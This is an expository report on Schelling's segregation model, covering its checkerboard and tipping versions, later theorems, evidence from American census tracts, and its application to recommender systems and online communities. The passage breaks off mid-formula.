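# Schelling's segregation model as a test of whether recommender and matching systems separate people without anyone intending it

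## Schelling's model and the question it raises about software

In social science, Schelling's segregation model shows how two groups can end up living apart even though everyone in them would have accepted a mixed neighbourhood. The American economist Thomas Schelling set it out in *Models of Segregation* (1969), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a California research institute, and at greater length in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He was concerned with race and housing in the United States, but the model needs only two kinds of counters, a board, and a rule for when a counter moves. Each move changes the surroundings of other counters, which can then cause some of them to move as well.

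Software now does much of the arranging that people once did themselves. It orders the posts they read, suggests groups and strangers to them, and in some cities assigns their children to schools. Its makers often want only to give each user something they will like. Can such software divide its users into groups that nobody asked for? Törnberg (2025) asks a version of this question about online communities in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (homophily is the tendency to form or keep ties with similar people). He uses the name "Schelling segregation effect" for an outcome in which people are far more separate than their own preferences demand. "Separation" here means that members of different groups meet, see or live beside one another less than they would under random mixing. This report uses the shorter name "Schelling effect" for such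 an outcome when it is produced by moves that trigger further moves.

A recommender system is software that ranks items, people, groups or places for each user, usually by predicting what the user will choose. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines the term broadly, as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or to set its order and prominence, including in search results (wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*). Freshfields' *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), a law firm's guide to the act, includes communities, groups and other users among the possible suggestions.

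Such a ranking can be simple at its core. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes how Twitter scored a post for a given user. Trained models predicted the probability of each of several reactions, and the software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added the results. With probabilities *p* and weights *w*, the score is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … , and posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X, as Twitter is now called, published newer code in January 2026 that also ranks by predicted engagement. Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that the weights do not seem to be included, so an outsider cannot reconstruct why one post ranks above another. The sum has no term for how mixed the people a user encounters should be. If a ranking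 of this form separates people, the separation must come from the predictions or from what users do with the results.

A matching system is software that pairs people with partners or assigns them to limited places, using the preferences of one or both sides. Examples include programs that fill schools from families' ranked lists and programs that pair tenants with flats. Unlike a recommender, which can show the same post to many users, a matching system has to deal with scarcity, because a school place given to one child is no longer available to another.

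### Where segregation comes from

Schelling began his 1971 paper by listing several sources of segregation. Some segregation results from the practices of organisations, and some from specialised communication systems, of which separate languages are the clearest example. Some results from correlation with another variable that is unevenly distributed. For example, if people live on different streets according to income, and income is correlated with skin colour, the streets will tend to be segregated by colour too. The rest results from the interplay of individual choices.

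He found all of these in churchgoing. If white members keep black people out of their church, or the reverse, the segregation is organised. If black people happen to be Baptists and white people Methodists, they will be separated on Sunday morning whether they intend it or not. If people on both sides pick the church where they feel more comfortable among their own, the segregation results from individual choices that nobody directed. And if people advertise rooms for rent on the church bulletin board, black tenants will rent from black landlords and white tenants from white ones, because they see the advertisements at their own church.

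Schelling's famous model covers only how individual choices interact. He deliberately left out organised discrimination and economic sorting, and conceded that his own subject might rank only third in importance on grounds of civil rights and equity. Software can resemble the sources he left out at least as closely as the one he kept. The bulletin board is similar to a recommender system in that it determines who hears of which room, even if nobody who pins up a card there cares about colour. A matching system that gives priority to children who live near a school reproduces residential segregation in the classroom, because where children live is correlated with colour. A platform that admits only some people to a service separates them through an organisational practice. Finding that a platform's users are separated therefore doesn't establish a Schelling effect, since any of the other sources,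 or several at once, could have produced the same result.

Schelling thought that the lines between these causes of separation blur. His example was college professors, who cluster partly because they earn similar salaries and partly because some of them like academic neighbours, but also because they hear about vacant houses from other professors, and those houses are near professors. Income differences might start a separation that choices then complete, and he doubted that removing the income differences would undo it.

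### The checkerboard

Schelling published several models together. The one that people usually mean by "the Schelling model" takes place on a checkerboard, and its rules are these:

1. Two groups of people, as counters, stand at random on the squares of a board, one to a square. About a quarter to three-tenths of the squares stay vacant so that there is room to move.
2. A person's neighbourhood is the eight squares around their own. On an edge there are only five, in a corner three.
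3. Everyone has a threshold: the smallest share of similar others a person needs in order to stay. With *s* similar and *d* different neighbours, a person is content if *s*/(*s* + *d*) is at least the threshold. Vacant squares do not count.
4. A discontented person moves to the nearest vacant square that meets the threshold, counting squares across and down. A contented person stays.
5. People take turns. Anyone who becomes discontented along the way gets a turn too, and the process stops when nobody wants to move any more.

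Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, notes that Schelling's original moving rule does not specify what happens when two suitable squares are equally near, or when there is none. He suggests choosing at random in the first case and staying put in the second. He also shows that the social scientist James Sakoda already had a checkerboard model of social interaction in his 1949 dissertation. Sakoda published a more general version in the same journal as Schelling, one issue before him, and in a certain sense Schelling's model is a special case of it.

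Nobody in the model looks ahead, and nobody objects to the other group as such. A person whose threshold is one-half is perfectly happy with a neighbourhood split down the middle. The trouble is in what a move does to other people, and this is easiest to see on a board small enough to check by hand. Here are five X's and six O's on sixteen squares, with dots for vacancies and a threshold of one-half for everybody:

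```
 start       move 1      move 2      move 3

X O O .     X O O .     . O O .     . O O .
. X O O     . . O O     . . O O     . O O O
O O . X     O O X X     O O X X     O . X X
. . X X     . . X X     . X X X     . X X X
```

At the start only one person is discontented, the X in the second row and second column. Only one of its six neighbours is an X. Moving to the vacant square directly to its left would leave it discontented (one X among four neighbours), as would moving to the vacant square two rows below it (one among three). The vacant square in the third row has three X's among six neighbours, exactly half, so the X moves there.

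The X in the top left corner was satisfied because its two neighbours were an X and an O. With the neighbouring X gone, its only neighbour is an O. Its threshold hasn't changed, but it now falls below it and has to move. The only vacancy that will satisfy it is in the bottom row, second column, where two of the four neighbours are X's.

The O in the third row and second column had two O's among its four neighbours, which was just enough, but that arrival makes it two among five. This O moves up one square, where four of its five neighbours are O's, and then everyone on the board is content.

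Three people moved, although only one was discontented at first. The corner X moved because someone similar had left, and the O moved because someone different had arrived. Any move in the model can prompt others in both ways. The share of neighbours who were of the same kind, counted across everyone on the board, rose from 55% to 74%, although nobody had asked for more than 50%.

### What Schelling found on the line and the board

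Schelling worked by hand and encouraged readers to do the same with coins. In his simplest experiment, he used a column of random digits to arrange 70 people, 35 stars and 35 zeros, in a line rather than on a board. Each person wanted at least four of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of their own kind. At the start, 12 stars and 14 zeros were discontented. They moved in turn, each squeezing in between two others at the nearest point where the demand would be met. After that round, eight other people had become discontented, and once they had moved too, everyone was content.

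By then the line had become six solid blocks, averaging about twelve people each. Similar people made up 81.5% of all neighbours. Counting themselves, people had wanted a majority of five to four and had got one of more than five to one. Thirty of the 70 had no neighbour of the other kind. All 70 would also have been content if stars and zeros had alternated along the line, because exactly half of each person's neighbours would have been similar. But people who move one at a time from a random start do not find that arrangement.

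Schelling placed 138 people on a checkerboard with 13 rows and 16 columns and again set the threshold at one-half. In the random arrangement, zeros had on average 53% similar neighbours and stars 46%, and 43 people were discontented. He played this starting position twice, moving people in a different order each time. When he worked outward from the centre, zeros ended up with five-sixths similar neighbours and stars with four-fifths. The number of people with no neighbour of the other kind rose from 13 to 54, about 40% of the population. When he worked from the upper left corner, two-thirds of both groups had no such neighbour. The order of the moves changed the particular map a great deal, but changed its general character much less.

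The threshold, however, mattered a lot. When it was one-half or more, people finished with upwards of four similar neighbours for each different one. When it was about one-third, the ratio stayed under one and a half to one, which Schelling called slight. He attributed the steep rise in separation between roughly 35% and 50% to three effects that compound. A higher threshold makes more people discontented at the outset. It also sends each mover to a place with more neighbours of their own kind, and each move then dislodges more people who had been content.

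Retellings of the model tend to describe more dramatic results than Schelling's own. Törnberg, for example, writes that a demand for only 30% similar neighbours leads to near-complete segregation, which Schelling's boards do not show. How low the threshold can go and still produce strong separation depends on details of the rules, and later theorems and tests in real cities provide a good deal of information about it.

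Some of Schelling's lesser-known variations may be more interesting for software than his main result. In one, people wanted three similar neighbours in the eight surrounding squares and didn't care whether the other squares were vacant or held members of the other group. Although nobody was avoiding the other group, just over 75% of neighbours were similar at the end, and 38% of people had no neighbour from the other group, nearly as many as when everyone insisted that half their neighbours be similar. A program that helps people find similar company without shielding them from anyone is meant to satisfy this kind of preference.

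The outcome depended on the relative size of the groups. When stars outnumbered zeros by about two to one and everyone wanted at least two similar neighbours, the zeros went from having half as many similar neighbours as different ones to having twice as many. When a minority is scattered, few places happen to have enough of its members together, so the discontented ones all move to those places and form large clusters. On the line, Schelling estimated that a minority of 10%, each of whom wanted half their neighbours to be similar, would gather in clusters of more than a hundred. Limiting how far people could travel made the clusters smaller, because people joined small groups nearby, which then grew. Everyone was still satisfied, provided that people who found no suitable place within reach would settle for a slightly worse one.

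Schelling also modelled people who wanted a mixture and would leave if their neighbourhood became too uniform. They needed many more moves to settle, and more of them could never be satisfied. The patterns they formed were as far from random as the segregated ones.

Schelling's samples were small, and he offered his generalisations as hypotheses. He did not expect the percentages to hold outside the board, but he thought comparisons might, such as what happens when a minority shrinks. That seems right, and it means that 81.5% and 40% can't serve as forecasts for a social network.

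### Fixed boundaries and tipping

On the checkerboard, everyone has a slightly different neighbourhood, centred on themselves. Schelling's other main model has a single area that people are either in or out of, and only the overall mix inside it matters. He remarked that "residence" in this model could just as well mean membership of a club, a church or a university, or being a customer of a restaurant, which is why the model comes up when people think about online groups.

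Everyone prefers being in the area to being outside it, as long as they can tolerate the mix, and people differ in how much they tolerate. The least tolerant leave first, the most tolerant enter first, and people who have left may come back. People know the current mix but don't predict how it will change.

Take Schelling's first example, with 100 white people and 50 black people who might live there. The most tolerant white person accepts two black residents for each white one. In the language of thresholds, this person needs the area to be at least one-third white. The median white person accepts equal numbers, a threshold of one-half, and the least tolerant accepts no black residents at all. Between these points tolerance falls in a straight line. If *W* white people are present, and they are the most tolerant *W*, then the least tolerant among them accepts 2(1 − *W*/100) black residents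 per white one. All *W* of them together are therefore content with at most

2*W*(1 − *W*/100)

black residents. For 25 white residents this comes to 37.5, for 50 it comes to 50, and for 90 it has dropped to 18. The curve rises and then falls because each extra white resident makes room for more black residents in the ratio but is also less tolerant than everyone who came before. Black people have the same spread of tolerance in this example, and as there are 50 of them, *B* black residents accept at most 2*B*(1 − *B*/50) white residents. That curve reaches its peak at *B* = 25, where the limit is 25 white residents. No number of black residents, large or small, will all put up with 26.

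Suppose the area starts with 25 white and 25 black residents. The white residents could live with 37 black ones and have 25. The black residents are exactly at their limit. All 50 people are content, and if the story stopped there the area would stay mixed. But there are white people outside who would also be content inside, and one of them moves in. This is what the black residents now face:

| Black residents present | White residents per black resident that the least tolerant of them accepts | Actual ratio with 26 white residents |
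|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 2.60 |

The least tolerant black resident leaves because the ratio exceeds their limit by four hundredths. The next resident is a little more tolerant, but the first departure has worsened the ratio by slightly more than the difference between their limits, so they leave too. Each further exit widens the gap, while more white people move in. The area ends up with 100 white residents and no black ones, though nobody has become more hostile than they were when all 50 were content.

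Suppose the area instead starts with 20 white and 33 black residents. Twenty white residents accept at most 32 black residents, so one of them leaves. The remaining 19 accept only 30, so another leaves, and this continues until none remain. The black residents are comfortable throughout, since 33 of them would accept 22 white residents, and more black residents move in as the white residents leave. The area ends up with 50 black residents and no white ones.

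Both starting points could have grown out of the same situation. With 20 residents of each group, everyone is content and more people from both groups want to move in. If white people arrive faster, their number passes 25 and the black residents begin to leave. If black people arrive faster, the reverse happens. The outcome depends on the speed of arrival, which neither group has a preference about. Software can easily change that speed, for instance by suggesting an online group to one kind of user more often than to another.

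A tipping point is a composition of this sort, past which departures lead to more departures. Here the 26th white resident takes the area past that point. Nobody needs to regard 26 as special, since the number follows from the full spread of tolerance and the size of both groups. Schelling found no reason in the model to expect an important break at about 20% black residents, the share that many Americans then thought white residents could tolerate. People's typical tolerance is a different quantity from the point at which an area tips. Tipping also happens outside race and housing. Schelling describes an ice cream parlour in Lexington, Massachusetts, that closed after it tipped to teenagers and the shoppers and mothers with small children stopped coming.

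Tipping is not inevitable, either. Schelling also worked through a case with 100 people in each group, in which the most tolerant accept five of the other group for each of their own and the median person accepts two and a half. Here 5*W*(1 − *W*/100) equals *W* at *W* = 80, and a mixture of 80 and 80 is stable because if a few people leave, others from their group move in. Whether the same people end up mixed or separated depends on who is in the area at the start. The area reaches the stable mixture from any start at which somewhat more than 40% of each group is present. But an all-white or all-black area is also stable, and more than a quarter of the other group would have to move in together to dislodge it.

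Schelling noticed only after finishing the analysis that it did not require anyone to prefer separation. One can read each person's limit as the point where the drawbacks of being heavily outnumbered outweigh a real liking for mixed company, without changing any curve or outcome. People who would all have liked the area mixed can empty it of one group as surely as people who merely tolerate each other. An observer cannot tell from an area's final composition alone, or from a platform's membership lists alone, whether people liked mixed company or only tolerated it.

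## Checking when mild preferences produce strong separation

Separation can arise even among people whose first choice is an even mixture. Zhang (2011) proved this for a version of the checkerboard model in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*. The practical reason for the work was a gap between the neighbourhoods people said they preferred and the ones they lived in. In a survey of several American cities in the 1990s, half of the black respondents picked a half-black, half-white neighbourhood as the most attractive, and 99% were willing to move into one. Yet in the 1990 census, only about 3% of black residents in Chicago, Cleveland and Detroit lived in a neighbourhood that was 40% to 60% black.

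Zhang's board has no vacant squares, so people move by swapping places. Each person has eight neighbours and a payoff that depends on how many of them are similar. In the simulations, the payoff was 0 with no similar neighbours, rose by 0.25 with each one up to four, where it reached 1, and then fell by 0.1 with each further one, to 0.6 with eight. Everyone therefore does best with an even split, but would otherwise rather be in the majority than in the minority.

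At each step, two people from different neighbourhoods consider a swap. They judge it by their combined payoff, because whoever gains can compensate whoever loses. If their combined payoff is *V* now and would be *U* after the swap, they swap with probability *e*^(10*U*) / (*e*^(10*U*) + *e*^(10*V*)), so they usually accept improvements but occasionally accept a loss.

Suppose a black person with *s* similar neighbours swaps with a white person who has *t*. The black person takes over a place with *t* white neighbours, and therefore 8 − *t* black ones. The white person likewise ends up with 8 − *s* similar neighbours. With these payoffs, their total gain is

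0.15 × (8 − *s* − *t*).

The 0.15 is the payoff for having only similar neighbours, 0.6, divided by four. The payoff for an even mixture cancels out, so how much people like mixed neighbourhoods doesn't affect which swaps they find worthwhile. The swap also lowers the number of neighbouring pairs of different colours by 2 × (8 − *s* − *t*), so every swap that raises the two people's combined payoff makes the board more separated.

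A checkerboard, in which everybody has four similar neighbours, is the best outcome for everyone, but it doesn't last. Two people there neither gain nor lose by swapping, so they swap half the time. Their old and new neighbours then have three or five similar neighbours instead of four. A black person and a white person with three each can now gain 0.3 between them by swapping, and they do so 95% of the time, which unsettles more people. In a completely separated city, a black person and a white person who live well inside their own areas would lose 1.2 between them by swapping, so they do it about six times in a million. Most people there would prefer a mixed neighbourhood, but the only mixed neighbourhoods left are along the border.

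Zhang simulated this with 900 people. The checkerboard pattern began to break down at once. A pattern of stripes, with two rows of each colour, held for a while because any swap involved a loss, but it broke down after enough of these losing swaps had happened by chance. Both patterns ended in complete separation. Zhang proved that if chance plays a small enough part, the board is completely separated almost all the time in the long run.

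The theorem holds only if people prefer being surrounded by their own group to being surrounded by the other. If they disliked the two extremes equally, the gain from every swap would be zero, and the board would have no tendency toward separation or mixing. Neighbourhoods must also be small compared with the city. If everybody counted everybody else as a neighbour, no swap could change anyone's surroundings.

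The result doesn't seem to depend on how people bargain in Zhang's game, which may be unrealistic. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) notes that a swap in that game can leave one or both people worse off. Pancs and Vriend (2007), whose work Zhang summarises, instead let people who preferred an even split choose the best place open to them. They proved that on a ring, complete separation was the only possible long-run outcome. They could not extend the proof to two dimensions, but their simulations there tended to end in separation too.

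A more serious limitation is that complete separation, even if it is the eventual outcome, may take longer than a human lifetime. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work showing that processes of this type soon reach a moderately separated state and then stay near it for an enormous number of steps.

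### How large the clusters get

When people never accept a worse place, separation can be much weaker. Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012), in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation*, gave the first rigorous analysis of such a model. They placed people of two types at random on a ring. Each person's neighborhood included the *w* nearest people on either side and themselves, and they were content if at least half of it was their own type. At each step, two discontented people of opposite types swapped places if this would make both content.

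Brandt and colleagues proved that the average length of a stretch of similar people at the end depends only on *w*, not on the size of the ring. Later work showed that it grows at most in proportion to *w*. The reason is that *w* + 1 similar people in a row, which Brandt and colleagues call a firewall, can never break up. Each of them has at least *w* similar neighbours and so, counting themselves, a majority, whatever happens outside the row. Firewalls of both types form fairly close to any point on the ring, so a growing stretch soon runs into one of the other type and stops.

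This is why "segregation" in these results may mean a patchwork of local clusters rather than a city split in two. Schelling's line of 70 people formed six blocks of about twelve. If his line behaves like the ring, 7,000 people would form about 600 blocks of similar length. Brandt and colleagues describe their outcome as nearly integrated, while Schelling thought his was strongly separated. Both descriptions are fair, because a person in the middle of a block has only similar neighbours but lives a short walk from the other group.

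Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013), in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation*, worked out what happens on the ring at other thresholds. Their results hold for large neighbourhoods on a much larger ring:

| Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Almost nobody ever moves, and the random mixture stays |
| Between about 0.353 and one-half | The length of stretches grows exponentially with *w* |
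| One-half | Stretches stay short, as in Brandt and colleagues' result |
| Above one-half | Complete separation, with each group in a single stretch |

In the second row, between 0.353 and one-half, more tolerant people surprisingly end up in larger clusters. The number of people who are discontented at the start helps explain this. If each person has 100 randomly placed neighbours and wants at least 50 to be similar, about 46% are discontented at the start. Clusters begin to form everywhere and soon block one another. If people want only 40, fewer than 2% are discontented, so clusters start in only a few places, far apart. Each cluster can make people who were content discontented as it reaches them, so it can spread a long way before it meets a cluster of the other type.

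Immorlica and colleagues proved a similar result in two dimensions, for thresholds slightly below one-half. In their model, each person's neighbourhood is a square that extends *w* places in every direction. A discontented person changes type instead of swapping places, as if they had left the city and someone from the other group had taken the vacancy. If the threshold is (1 − *ε*)/2, the expected radius of the single-type area around a random person is at least *e*^(*cε*²*w*²), where *c* is a positive constant. Clusters therefore grow exponentially with the area of the neighbourhood and shrink as the threshold rises towards one-half. Most people who are discontented at the start cause only a few changes nearby. Large clusters grow from rarer spots where the initial imbalance is slightly greater.

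The size of even these clusters depends on the neighbourhood, not the population, so a large enough city would still contain many of them. The theorem doesn't give the value of *c*, so it can't predict the size of a cluster in any actual city. According to related work that Immorlica and colleagues describe, hardly anyone in the same kind of open city changes type when both thresholds are below one-quarter. If the two groups' thresholds differ, the less tolerant group can take over almost completely, because the supply of newcomers never runs out.

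These theorems seem to contradict Schelling, who found that higher thresholds brought more separation, but his neighbourhoods had only eight people, and results differ when neighbourhoods are that small. At a threshold of three-eighths, about 14% of a random population with eight neighbours each is discontented, so separation can start in many places. Thresholds are also rounded up in small neighbourhoods, because people can't have a fraction of a neighbour. A person with eight neighbours who wants 30% of them to be similar, as in many retellings of the model, needs three, or 37.5%. According to *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026), only 23 distinct thresholds exist when people have at most eight neighbours, so a small change in preference often has no effect and sometimes has a large one.

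The shape of the network also matters. *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025) reports simulations with two groups of equal size in a dense network. The groups separated at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 but not at 0.5. This fits Zhang's condition about neighbourhoods, since the closer people are to being connected to everyone, the less a single move can change what any of them sees.

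### Sharp thresholds and gradual responses

People in Schelling's model stay when 50% of their neighbors are like them and leave at 49%. Real people presumably become gradually more likely to leave as the mix changes, and for a few years it seemed that this difference might invalidate Schelling's result. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare simulated both kinds of response and concluded that only sharp thresholds produced strong separation.

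Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy tried to reproduce Bruch and Mare's result in 2009 and found an error in the simulation. With the error corrected, gradual responses separated people too. Bruch and Mare acknowledged the mistake in a reply. The dispute drew attention to how much chance affects people's choices.

Zhang's model supports the correction because people in it still separate, even though their payoffs rise and fall gradually and they choose with some randomness. But this result depends on the amount of randomness. If the mix of neighbours counted for only a tenth as much in people's decisions, compared with everything else that makes a home attractive, the two people who could gain 0.3 by swapping would do so 57% of the time instead of 95%. The two who would lose 1.2 by crossing into each other's areas would do it 23% of the time instead of six times in a million,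 and clusters would keep dissolving. Immorlica and colleagues mention a theorem to this effect by Bhakta, Miracle and Randall, in whose model a little randomness leads slowly to an almost fully separated state, while a lot leads quickly to a well-mixed one.

Differences in people's thresholds can also increase or reduce separation. In *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, when thresholds varied, the least tolerant people drove separation even though average tolerance was moderate. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, gives an example of the opposite for a single area with fixed boundaries. If white people's thresholds follow a bell curve centered on 75% with a standard deviation of ten points, the area tips at about 86% white and ends up either almost all white or with no white residents. But if a third of white people have a threshold of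 30%, a third 60% and a third 90%, the area can also settle at one-third or two-thirds white. The chain reaction stops because one group's departure doesn't push the white share below the next group's threshold. The outcome therefore depends on whether the distribution of thresholds has gaps, which can't be determined from the average.

Someone who wants to apply the model elsewhere therefore has several things to check:

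1. People respond to a small part of the population around them, and not to the population as a whole.
2. They would rather be among their own group only than among the other group only, even if they like a mixture best.
3. Their moves change the surroundings of others, who can move in turn.
4. The mix weighs heavily in their decisions compared with everything else, including chance.
5. Enough people are near their limits for one departure to lead to another.

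### Tests in American cities

The model was meant for housing, so researchers have tested it most thoroughly there. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008) looked for tipping points between 1970 and 2000 in American census tracts, which are districts of a few thousand people. For each metropolitan area, they used two-thirds of the tracts to find the minority share at which a tract's white population grew as fast as the area's white population. They then used the remaining tracts to test whether white population growth dropped suddenly at that point.

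Card and colleagues found tipping points in most cities, at minority shares of between 5% and 20%. The change in white population over a decade was lower in tracts just past the tipping point than in tracts just below it. The difference was about 12% of a tract's initial population in the 1970s, 14% in the 1980s and 7% in the 1990s. Cities whose white residents expressed more tolerant attitudes had higher tipping points, as expected if preferences caused the tipping.

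Easterly used the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. If tipping explains neighbourhood change, tracts whose white share was above the tipping point in 1970 should have stayed white or become whiter, and those below it should have lost their white residents. Easterly fitted a flexible curve to the change in white share in more than 41,000 tracts over 30 years and found no such division. According to the curve, the white share fell by about 27 percentage points by 2000 in a tract that was 90% white in 1970, and by about 13 points in a tract that was half white. When Easterly let the curve shift up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point.

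This is strong evidence against the simple story in which mixed neighbourhoods lose their white residents and white ones keep theirs, but weaker evidence against tipping itself. The non-white population of these areas nearly tripled over the period while the white population grew by 15%, so the white share had to fall in most places, and a general fall could hide a tipping point in the fitted curve. Easterly also had no data from before 1970, when tipping may have been more common. Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018) cite an estimate by Shertzer and Walsh that white flight accounts for 34% to 50% of the increase in segregation from 1910 to 1930.

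Both tests assume that tracts have fixed boundaries and that residents ignore neighbouring tracts. In *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, Davis, Easton and Thies (2025) asked whether the checkerboard, where neighbourhoods overlap, describes cities better. If people also care about nearby tracts, tracts with the same majority should form clusters, with racial change happening at their edges. If people care only about their own tract, change could happen anywhere.

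The checkerboard model fit the evidence much better. Between 80% and 89% of people lived in clusters of at least five adjoining tracts in which their own group was the largest. In the 1970s, the white share fell by more than 25 percentage points in 3,845 of 35,725 tracts. More than half of those 3,845 tracts lay at the boundary between a white and a minority cluster, and about 80% were either at the boundary or linked to it by an unbroken chain of tracts where the white share also fell that much.

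Davis and colleagues then repeated Card and colleagues' analysis separately for three kinds of tract. In the table below, "near" tracts are urban tracts inside a minority cluster or within about two tracts of a cluster boundary, and suburban tracts have fewer than 1,000 people per square kilometre. The first three rows show the estimated jump in white population at the tipping point, as a percentage of the tract's initial population.

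| | All tracts | Urban, near | Urban, far | Suburban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, 1970s | −12.1 | −6.8 | −1.8 | −13.8 |
| Jump, 1980s | −13.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −19.6 |
| Jump, 1990s | −7.3 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −3.3 |
| Tracts whose white share fell by more than 25 points, 1970s | 10.8% | 24.8% | 7.2% | 3.8% |

The large jumps of the 1970s and 1980s come from the suburbs, where hardly any tracts lost their white majority. White people were moving into new suburbs and choosing the whitest ones, so growth was faster on the whiter side of the supposed tipping point. Their choices reflected a preference about race, but nobody was leaving because others had arrived. In urban tracts far from any boundary, where the fixed-boundary model should apply most cleanly, the jump was close to zero in the first two decades. Near the boundaries it was real but modest, averaging about 5%.

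The estimated size of the tipping effects depends on the method. In the July 2024 version of the study, Davis and colleagues used newer techniques for estimating jumps and left out tracts whose population had grown by more than 60%. The jumps that had been significant became precisely measured zeros. In the 2025 version, they stay closer to the original method and make a milder claim in their summary, that tipping effects near minority clusters are less than half as large as the earlier pooled estimates.

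Davis and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Schelling's checkerboard model predicts that clusters grow at their edges, but estate agents who steer black buyers to streets next to black areas would produce the same pattern. The pattern also doesn't have to involve race. *Strong Spatial Spillovers Determine Neighborhood Shape and Neighborhood Change* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds the same concentration of change at boundaries in a model where people sort by income.

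### What a model of this kind can establish

Many social scientists once explained residential segregation in the United States mainly by discrimination in the housing market. Schelling's model showed that strong separation can arise without discrimination, and even without anyone wanting it. *Emergence* (2025), a review of work across several sciences, states that "observation of segregation does not necessarily imply racism". That is correct, but segregation doesn't imply the absence of racism either, and a model that leaves out discrimination can't be used to estimate how much there was.

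In his notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model beautiful and profound but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America began. Easterly similarly argues that Schelling did a superb job of showing that weak preferences could cause massive tipping, but that the model is too simple to explain why real neighbourhoods are segregated.

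*Credible Worlds* (2000), by the economist Robert Sugden, considers how a result in a model can support a conclusion about the real world, with the checkerboard as one of the main examples. In Sugden's view, a modeller invents a world, and readers apply its lesson to the real one by induction. If separation arises in many different invented cities, and real cities look as though they could belong to the same family, then it is reasonable to suspect the same cause in both. Robustness therefore matters, and the theorems and simulations above are the right kind of evidence for it. They also show its limits, since the outcome ranges from almost no movement to complete separation depending on the threshold and the amount of chance.

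The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that credibility is not enough, because a model's lesson carries over only if the model has isolated a tendency that still operates when other causes are present. Till Grüne-Yanoff, in *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009), defended a more modest use. We can learn from a model that resembles no real city if it refutes a belief about what is possible, such as the belief that strong segregation must come from strong prejudice. On this reading, Schelling proved that a mechanism is sufficient to produce strong segregation, but no refinement of the model alone could prove that it produced any particular pattern.

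More data on the final pattern wouldn't show whether Schelling's mechanism produced it. Davis and colleagues point out that even the fixed-boundary model, which fits badly, can reproduce any map of a city if each place is allowed its own attraction for each group. Showing that the mechanism was at work requires observing the moves and what triggered them. In *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, Bayer, Casey and colleagues compared homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race next door with those who got one slightly further away on the same block. Both groups lived in practically the same place, with the same schools and similar house prices, so a difference in how often they moved would point to the neighbour. Black and white homeowners alike were more likely to move when the newcomer was next door. This is direct evidence that one household responds to the arrival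 of another, as Schelling's model assumes, but it doesn't show how far each move goes on to trigger others.

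## Deciding what counts as moving on a platform

A move on Schelling's checkerboard changes the neighbours of the person who moves, the people they leave and the people they join. Online, a move may change only the mover's own surroundings. Unfollowing an account changes the user's own feed and no one else's. A member who leaves a forum changes it for those who remain only if they had noticed the member, so when someone who never posted leaves, the others see no difference.

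To apply the model to a platform, one therefore has to say what a user's neighbourhood is and whose neighbourhood changes when the user moves:

| Move | Neighbourhood | Whose neighbourhood changes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a group or forum | The members a user comes across there | The user's, and that of everyone in the old group and the new one |
| Unfollowing an account | The accounts the user follows | Only the user's |
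| Ending a mutual friendship | The user's friends | The user's and the former friend's |
| Changing platform | The people a user comes across on the whole site | The user's, and that of their contacts on both sites |

A group or forum resembles the area with fixed boundaries in Schelling's model, but a person with one home can belong to twenty groups. They can leave one group without joining another, and they never have to wait for a vacancy. They also rarely meet all the members, which matters a great deal.

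Changing platform is a similar move on a larger scale. Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, mentions that some researchers call the result "echo platforms", because whole sites now attract audiences with different politics. Leaving a platform is harder than leaving a group, since a user gives up all their contacts on the site at once and has few other sites to choose from, so people will presumably put up with more before they leave.

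### Leaving a community

Törnberg's paper, the published version of the 2025 study, translates Schelling's model directly to online groups. Its rules are these:

1. There are 2,000 users, each with one of two opinions, which never changes. They start at random in 20 communities, so each community has about 100 members.
2. At each step, the program picks a user at random 2,000 times, which gives everyone one turn per step on average.
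3. On their turn, a user meets ten randomly chosen members of their community. The share who hold the user's own opinion is *f*.
4. If *f* is no greater than a number θ, the user leaves for another community, which the program picks at random. Otherwise the user stays.
5. The run ends after 50 steps, whether or not people have stopped moving.

In Törnberg's model, no algorithm filters what users see, and nobody looks at the mix in a community before joining it. Törnberg ran the model 30 times for each value of θ. The communities stayed mixed at very low values, but from about 0.1 upwards they ended up almost completely separated, often in only a few steps at 0.2. The results were much the same with 1,000 to 8,000 users and 10 to 80 communities. The routes between communities may not matter much either. *Can topology reshape segregation patterns?* (2015) reports simulations of Schelling's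 model in which people move between city districts, and the separation did not depend on how the network linked the districts.

Chance starts the process. If a share *p* of a community holds a user's opinion, the number of similar people among *k* contacts follows a binomial distribution. The user leaves if that number is at most θ*k*, rounded down. With ten contacts and θ = 0.1, a user leaves after meeting no similar people or only one, which has a probability of

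(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9.

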